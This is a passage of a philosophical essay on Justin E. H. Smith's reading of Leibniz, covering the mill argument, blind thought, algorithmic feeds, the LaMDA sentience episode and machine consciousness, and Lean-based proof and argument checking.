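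This probably saves Leibniz from contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a horse has a single rule of its own and a cogwheel doesn't. Leibniz needs the soul to explain that difference. In his *New System* of 1695, he says that a soul or form gives a living body a unity corresponding to what we call the self. A machine made by a craftsman has no such unity, and is one thing only in the way an army or a herd is.

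Smith himself accepts that the doctrine of endless nesting is wrong as biology, because living bodies, like matter in general, have a lower limit to their complexity. Even the spirals of Romanesco broccoli stop after a few rounds. Below the molecules of a cell there are only atoms, which are no more alive in a horse than in a calculator, so nobody today can use the doctrine to show that a brain differs in kind from a computer.

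Reproduction is not an easy substitute. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle teased Descartes's followers by saying that a male and a female dog-machine, put side by side, will eventually produce a third little machine, but two watches never will. Nachtomy notes that the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleagues took up this challenge in the 1950s, and that people have since made many self-reproducing computer simulations.

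### The mill

Leibniz's best-known argument about machines and minds doesn't depend on infinity. It comes in section 17 of the *Monadology*, and its steps are these:

1. Suppose that there is a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive.
2. Imagine it enlarged, with all its proportions kept, until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The change of size makes no difference to how it works, so if it perceived before, it perceives now.
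3. A visitor who inspects the whole interior will find only parts that push one another.
4. Shapes, motions and pushes never explain a perception.
5. So the structure of the machine does not explain perception, and we must look for perception in a simple substance, which has no parts.

The fourth step matters most, and Leibniz's definition of perception helps to explain why he believed it. For him, a perception is a state in which one thing represents many things at once. Someone who looks across a market square takes in the stalls, the people and the church together. In a mill, each wheel has its own motion, and no single part has them all. Perception in this sense is more basic than consciousness. Leibniz used "apperception" for reflective awareness of one's own perceptions, and he meant the mill to show that a mechanism can't account even for bare perception.

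The usual reply is that the visitor is looking too closely at the parts to see what the whole machine is doing. Suppose we enlarge Leibniz's calculator and walk around in it while somebody uses it to multiply 365 by 24. We would see drums turning and teeth catching on wheels, but nothing that looked like multiplication, because it is the whole machine that multiplies. If thinking is like that, a visitor could walk through a thinking machine and not recognize that it was thinking.

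A defender of Leibniz can answer that Leibniz wrote about explaining perception, not seeing it. A visitor who understands the drums can work out from their motions why the dials must show 8,760. Nobody can yet do the same for a toothache, because a full account of which parts push which still seems to leave open whether anything hurts. The reply does show that the third step proves little on its own. Philosophers still dispute the fourth. Some expect a better theory of the brain to explain experiences like pain, while others think no description of structure could.

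The mill argument also applies to brains, so anyone who believes that brains produce thought can't use it to show that computers don't. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells and electric charges, but no thoughts. Leibniz accepted this. He thought the brain was as mechanical as the rest of the body, and that perception belonged to the soul. Making the machine infinite wouldn't produce perception either, since that would only add more parts to push one another.

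### Blind thought

Leibniz could still expect machines to help with reasoning, because he thought that people do much of their own reasoning without attending to what it means. In "Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas" (1684), he called this "blind" or "symbolic" thought. Someone who reasons about a polygon with a thousand equal sides uses words in place of the ideas, without picturing the sides or keeping in mind what equality and a thousand are. He trusts that he could explain the ideas if he had to. Leibniz says that we think this way in algebra, in arithmetic, and almost everywhere else.

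Leibniz knew that reasoning with words without considering what they mean was risky, because someone doing so might never notice a contradiction. People can reason about "the fastest possible motion", for example, but no such motion is possible. If a wheel turned at that speed, one could lengthen a spoke beyond the rim, and its end would move faster than the rim.

Leibniz's number scheme of 1679 makes use of blind thought. A gearwheel could do the division because that step needed no understanding. Someone still has to analyse the concepts, choose the signs and grasp what the answer means. Leibniz could therefore mechanize the steps of reasoning and consistently deny that the mechanism thinks.

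In the *New Essays*, Leibniz adds that blind thoughts do little to move us. People can repeat sound arguments about virtue and go on living as before, because they have the words in mind without feeling anything.

### The reckoning engine and the thinking machine

Smith discusses the difference between calculating and thinking in "The Reckoning Engine and the Thinking Machine", the third chapter of *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*. The table of contents lists four sections in the chapter: "Aboutness", "They don't give a damn", "Dark Conjurations" and "The ruling principles of the day". Philosophers use "aboutness" to mean the way a thought is about something. A dial on Leibniz's calculator is about the number eight only because people read it that way, whereas a person's thought of eight seems to be about eight without anyone having to interpret it.

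The second title almost certainly echoes the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland thought that understanding ordinary language, such as a story about guilt or embarrassment, requires a being that cares about what happens to it. Epoché Magazine (2023) uses the same phrase to argue against trusting software with life-and-death decisions. The complaint fits Leibniz's remark that blind thoughts don't move us, but it differs from the mill argument. Haugeland might be satisfied by a machine that somehow had a stake in its own future, but Leibniz would still object that it was only an arrangement of parts.

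The chapter is also a history of attempted and faked machines. According to Australian Book Review, Smith suggests that even imaginary devices, such as Roger Bacon's talking head, opened up possibilities for later inventors. The arts magazine 4Columns highlights two stranger machines from the book: the nineteenth-century "ideoscope", one of Korsakov's devices for comparing ideas, and the eighteenth-century "defecating duck". The duck seemed to digest its food, but its maker had loaded the droppings beforehand.

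Smith uses the mill argument mainly against the idea that we live in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilizations run great numbers of simulations of people like us, then we are almost certainly in one. His argument assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. According to Porter, Smith thinks that believers in the simulation make one of two mistakes. Some reduce the brain to an inert mechanism, a view Smith thinks Leibniz discredited with his claim that in the mill "we will never find anything to explain a perception". Others treat computers as almost magical, as if they unleashed "mysterious forces".

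Porter doesn't say which chapter this comes from, but it suits the third, and "Dark Conjurations" would be a good title for the charge of magic. Smith has also written separately on the subject, complaining in *We Are Not Living in a 'Video Game Simulation'* that Elon Musk's version of the idea has lost some of Bostrom's rigour. In *We Are Still Not Living in a Simulation*, Smith-Ruiu (2022) refers readers to the book for more on the same problems.

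If the mill argument works, it undermines Bostrom's assumption. But Smith can't use it to conclude that the brain is more than a mechanism, because Leibniz, who invented the argument, thought the brain was a mechanism. Without appealing to Leibniz's immaterial soul, Smith can conclude at most that calling the brain a mechanism doesn't explain perception.

Smith's own argument is more about people than about machines. In the book's introduction, he says he wants to understand the limits of thinking by analogy between human beings and machines. He told Crockett that the crisis gets worse when people start to see themselves as algorithms. They then let Spotify choose their next song, handing a decision once "governed by inspiration" to a machine that is incapable of inspiration. This worry is Smith's, not Leibniz's, and it doesn't depend on natural machines or blind thought. It doesn't strictly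 depend on the mill argument either, since a person could give up too many decisions to a machine that did think.

Smith also told Crockett that Leibniz wanted to free people from arithmetic so that they could think about morality and metaphysics. Leibniz hoped to calculate in those subjects too, but in every subject he left it to minds to understand the signs.

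## What Smith concludes about present-day AI

Smith thinks people have tried handing their reasoning over to machines, as Leibniz hoped, and that by the mid-2010s the hope had plainly failed. He also worries about how living with algorithms changes the way people see themselves, and he doubts that any existing machine is conscious.

### The failure of outsourced reason

Leibniz wanted machines to spare people drudgery such as long division, freeing them to think about subjects such as morality. He also trusted machines because they have no passions, which Smith told Crockett was partly why Leibniz expected outsourced reason to be an improvement. But using a machine to settle a quarrel between two empires by calculation goes much further than sparing people drudgery. The machine would have to work on questions of right and justice, which are among the moral questions Leibniz wanted to free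 people to think about.

The two hopes are compatible if the machine handles only the steps of the reasoning. Ministers would still have to agree on what "lawful heir" means and which treaties are in force, and the machine would then work out who inherits. In Smith's version, the machine announces who is right, which gives it more than the steps of the reasoning to handle.

Smith told Marshall that sometime between 2010 and 2016 it became "crystal clear" that the internet was not improving public deliberation. He suggested three possible turning points: the "Twitter-fueled" revolutions of the Arab Spring ended in bloodshed, campaigners manipulated big data to push Brexit through, and "a common internet troll" became president of the United States. He noticed the change in his own Facebook feed around 2011. The feed had at first shown him everything his contacts posted, in order, but now he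 was seeing "a lot more stupid stuff" and posts that were clearly nudging him in one direction or another.

Smith blames the companies' incentives, and calls it "the devil's ultimate trick" to convince users that their own weak characters are the problem. His own experience suggests that knowing about the trick offers little protection. He begins his 2024 Liberties essay, *A Series of Small Apocalypses*, by recalling how he got swept up in a Twitter frenzy under an alias, after he had written a book about resisting such things and closed his account. He proposes no policy, and thinks a government takeover of social media would be terrible too.

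This account is flawed because a social media feed is not what Leibniz proposed. He wanted the two sides in a dispute to agree on their signs, state their premises and check every step. A feed predicts which posts will hold a user's attention and puts them at the top, without taking in premises or drawing conclusions. Smith partly concedes this when he calls Twitter a "debate-themed video game", which is to debating as Grand Theft Auto is to stealing cars. If people on Twitter are almost never really debating, then what happened there doesn't show that calculation fails to settle debates.

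Leibniz also hoped for a great network of people pursuing knowledge together, and Smith could fairly answer that social media tested this hope. But it is a different hope from outsourcing reason, and by Smith's own account Wikipedia has largely fulfilled it. He finds Wikipedia's "details within details within details" very Leibnizian, and credits its quality to a few simple obstacles to vandalism and a rather small group of well-meaning editors.

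However, the feeds are evidence against one of Leibniz's assumptions. He trusted machines because they have no passions, but a feed has no passions either and still serves the interests of the company that owns it. Two empires relying on a reasoning machine would therefore have to ask who had built it.

Smith has not entirely given up on the old hope. In 2025 his online magazine, The Hinternet, offered a $10,000 prize for an essay on how technologies might help "to secure perpetual peace", a more modest request than one for a machine to determine which empire is right. *Hinternet Essay Prize Competition* (2025) acknowledged the historical connection between technological progress and war, and asked for proposals that would not compromise human freedom too much. In *Digital Plowshares* (2025), the announcement of the prize, the editors called themselves "children of the Enlightenment" despite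 their misgivings.

### People who see themselves as algorithms

Smith does not object to algorithms themselves, which people carried out on paper for centuries. He thinks the crisis began when their use spread from fairly narrow problems to social life as a whole, and that the greater danger is still their effect on how people see themselves.

Smith's usual example is music. Someone with a record collection has to choose what to play next, whereas Spotify will choose for him. Smith told Marshall that an algorithm only approximates a human decision. Someone who chooses for himself may choose "worse", for example by playing a song that has little in common with the last one, but Smith thinks the worse choice can be better for the person, because making such choices is part of staying human. Uber uses points like those in a video game to keep its drivers going, which he thinks changes how people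 understand work. People also count the minutes they spend sitting and standing, and track their heart rate and blood sugar. Smith fears that they will take the old command "know thyself" to mean checking a smartwatch. People have long compared themselves to machines, but he thinks comparing themselves to algorithms does more harm because it lets them hand over responsibility for their own development.

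Smith's claim is about how people see themselves, but these examples only show what they do. A driver may chase Uber's points because he needs the money, even though he thinks the scheme is silly. Someone with diabetes can check her blood sugar without mistaking the number for self-knowledge. Radio presenters chose people's songs for decades, and listeners didn't conclude that they were machines. Smith may be right about some self-tracking enthusiasts, but he would need evidence about people's beliefs to show that the problem is general.

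His worry is easier to defend if it is about skills. In a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg (2023), *Do technological innovations yield net gains in the long run?*, Smith described how medieval scholars trained themselves to memorize vast bodies of knowledge, and stopped once they could keep printed books on a shelf. He compares the loss of such a skill to the extinction of a species or a language. This loss is real whatever people believe about themselves. Greenberg replied that printing also allowed most people to read, which he considered a massive benefit. Smith's own experience is mixed. He told Crockett that constant use of Wikipedia had made him more encyclopedic, even when he is cut off from it.

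In an excerpt from his *Liberties* essay, subtitled "On the Real Threats of AI", Smith describes a crisis in education (Smith-Ruiu, 2024, *“A Series of Small Apocalypses” Out Now in Liberties*). He writes that the natural sciences increasingly dominate the humanities, whose scholars have to justify their work in terms that scientists and engineers set. But he sees a "delicious irony" in the rise of AI, which might finally "break us free of the machine metaphor of the human mind". Education could then be based on experience, which we have no evidence that machines can have. He admits that we have no falsifiable evidence that people have it either, but says that humanistic education has always assumed they do.

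AI could just as easily have the opposite effect, since someone who sees a program write fluent prose by predicting the next word may conclude that people talk the same way. Smith came close to this thought in *No Minds Without Other Minds*, a 2022 essay in The Hinternet, where he remarked that our habit of anticipating one another might look like "a mere variety of autofill" if we did it less smoothly.

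### Could a machine be conscious?

Smith wrote that essay about LaMDA, a language model built by Google. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, had published an edited transcript of his conversations with it and argued that it might be sentient and deserve legal protection. When people said that he had tried to get it a lawyer, he replied that LaMDA itself had asked him to get one.

Smith took LaMDA's claim to be sentient only as a sign that Google had succeeded in training it to talk like a person. LaMDA also falsely claimed to have sat in a classroom. Writing "Please don't burn me, I'm sentient!" on a piece of paper doesn't make the paper sentient. By the same reasoning, a trained system's denials and doubts about being conscious aren't evidence of whether it is. Scientific American reports that chatbots will usually deny being conscious, but that Anthropic's Claude 4 called itself "genuinely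 uncertain".

Conversations with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google scientist who worked on LaMDA, made Smith less dismissive. The human brain has tripled in size over the past six to eight million years, and Smith thinks social life was an important cause. People who lived in groups gained from predicting one another, and doing this well required a theory of mind, the ability to think about what someone else is thinking. Agüera y Arcas led Smith to ask whether consciousness might come from this ability. Other mental tasks, such as navigation, might not need consciousness.

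Smith tests the idea on himself. He had always supposed that his consciousness was purest when he lay awake staring at the ceiling. But the more the ceiling absorbs him, the less he is aware of himself as the person looking at it. When that awareness returns, so does his awareness of other people, living and dead, because he thinks of himself as one person among many. He describes this in Leibniz's terms, as a return from small perceptions to apperception, but "without sharing his commitments". Leibniz's authority does not support this part of the argument, because he would have denied that awareness of oneself brings awareness of any other mind except God's.

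Octopuses are a test case because they are clever but mostly live alone and die within about five years. Smith concludes that they are sentient, because they surely have sensations, but probably not conscious, because they lack the company of others among whom they could think of themselves as selves. LaMDA has no sensations, but it might be conscious if modelling other minds were enough for consciousness.

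Smith doubts that skill in conversation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness came late in animals, as a way of combining many sensations into a single self, and that a system without sensations has nothing of that kind to combine. He agrees with the philosopher Ned Block that if fish are sentient, the reason is their neurobiology, "not their facility in conversation". Smith adds that theory of mind developed among animals that feared other animals or wanted to eat them, mate with them or cuddle them. Language models have no such drives. But he allows that a machine might combine some other flow of information, and might skip stages that animals had to go through. He ends the essay mostly sceptical but promises to keep watching.

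Here Smith explains what consciousness is by how it came to be. This is the method of his book, and it has the same weakness here. If he is right that evolution made consciousness out of sensation, we know how animals came to have it, but not whether it could arise another way. Eyes evolved from light-sensitive patches of skin, yet cameras form images without having gone through that stage. Smith could reply that a camera forms an image without seeing anything. That is true, but he would then have to explain what seeing requires, and he can't do that from evolutionary history alone.

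The octopus also fits his theory badly. It hunts some animals and hides from others, and Smith names fear and hunger among the origins of theory of mind. In *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, an essay arguing that Claude and ChatGPT have subjective experiences, Samuel Hammond (2026) connects theory of mind with guarding against an enemy that can stalk and plan an ambush. Solitary animals need to guard against such enemies as much as social animals do.

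Smith explains "conscious" as "with-knowing", and says that what accompanies the knowing is an idea of a unified self. A reader of his essay commented that the Latin *conscius* seems originally to have meant someone who shares knowledge with another person, such as an accomplice. This meaning suits Smith's theory better than his own explanation of the word does, though a word's history proves nothing about minds.

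### Smith's later views

When Smith published some maddening dialogues with GPT-4, several readers suggested that he treat the program as if it were rational. In The Hinternet's *Cull the Robo-Dogs, Cherish the Dirt-Clods*, he compares their advice to a proposal Leibniz made by 1704. A priest who was unsure whether a humanlike infant found in the woods was human could say "If you are human, I baptize you", and the words would have no effect if the infant had no immortal soul. Leibniz was confident that a wild man with reason would soon show it. Waiting for signs of reason is less helpful with a language model, which shows outward signs from its first sentence, and people disagree about what those signs prove.

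By October 2023 Smith was more alarmed. He told Greenberg that information science was "perhaps" repeating the history of physics, in which research into the basic constituents of matter led to weapons that could destroy the world. He also argued that technology keeps creating new problems as it solves old ones, so human life has become neither better nor worse overall. He thought he would rather be born in the year 1000 than today. Greenberg objected that Smith was assuming other people shared his preferences.

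Smith's two views are also hard to reconcile, because a technology that destroyed the world would leave no benefits to balance the harm. And if technology always does roughly as much harm as good, the greed of social media companies explains less of what went wrong with the internet than he told Crockett it did.

In March 2025 Smith published an essay in The Hinternet called "'AGI' Is Impossible", subtitled "Either That or Defining It Is Entirely Arbitrary". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The title is bolder than anything he wrote about LaMDA, but it doesn't contradict that earlier essay, which was about consciousness.

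His remarks in *Back from the Oort Cloud* (2026) need more caution. The piece, published in The Hinternet, is an interview that supposedly first appeared in an Antwerp fashion magazine. In it Smith insists that the Oort cloud, a cloud of icy bodies around the solar system, is a natural language model whose "hallucinations" explain why people can tell stories. The Hinternet often mixes fact and invention. In 2025 it ran a post by "Justin Smith-Robot", who predicted that machine-aided writing would soon be the norm.

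Smith's comments on language and art in the interview seem more serious. He says the automation of language began with the first printed texts, though he didn't see this until language models arrived. He thinks empty public language, such as the writing on food packaging, prepared the way for machines to take over. He mostly rejects the complaint that AI images are theft, arguing that hip-hop producers also reuse other people's recordings. He also challenges critics to find a human-made prototype for Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a popular AI-generated character.

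In 2022, Smith worried mainly about algorithms that choose what people see and hear. In these comments he worries about machines that produce words, and he is more willing to admit that something new and good may come of them. His account of the past has also changed, and now draws on printing, which began in Europe about two centuries before Leibniz designed his calculator.

### Language models and Leibniz's plan

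Smith finished his book before ChatGPT appeared, and language models don't fit its history very neatly. A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and represents each by a long list of numbers. During training, a program adjusts these and many other numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token. In Leibniz's scheme of 1679, somebody had to define "human" before giving it a number. In a language model, the numbers for "human" depend on how people have used the word in millions of sentences, and nobody has to define it.

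The philosopher Sybille Krämer (2025) writes that written language works both as expressions that people interpret and as token statistics that machines can process. She thinks the relations between tokens contain a kind of "unconscious" knowledge that society has built up over time. Language models use these relations, so they don't need the list of simple concepts that Leibniz never found. But he wanted the list because it would provide a simple test of whether a conclusion follows, and no such test exists for a language model's answer. Since the model learns from what people have written, it can also pick up the passions and mistakes that Leibniz hoped to avoid.

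People still hope to outsource reason, now to language models, which resemble what Leibniz called blind thought. But the first idea in Smith's thread is that people can formalize natural language, and engineers built language models without formalizing it.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, is much closer to Leibniz's plan. Its users write in a formal language with exact definitions, and every step has to follow by a rule. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of major mathematical results that Lean then checked, so mathematicians who disagree about whether such a proof is valid can let a machine decide, much as Leibniz hoped. Graham Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that he and Caleb Ontiveros built to extend this approach beyond mathematics. So far it deals with philosophical questions about AI research. It records the premises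 of each argument and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Users can challenge this claim as well as the premises, which is sensible because few arguments outside mathematics are strict proofs. Pensatura also uses Lean to check formalized arguments and has some means of handling probabilities. But Lean cannot determine whether a premise about the world is true. Two governments that disagree about who fired first, or about whether a province has the right to secede, could still go to war even if each had a valid proof from its own premises.
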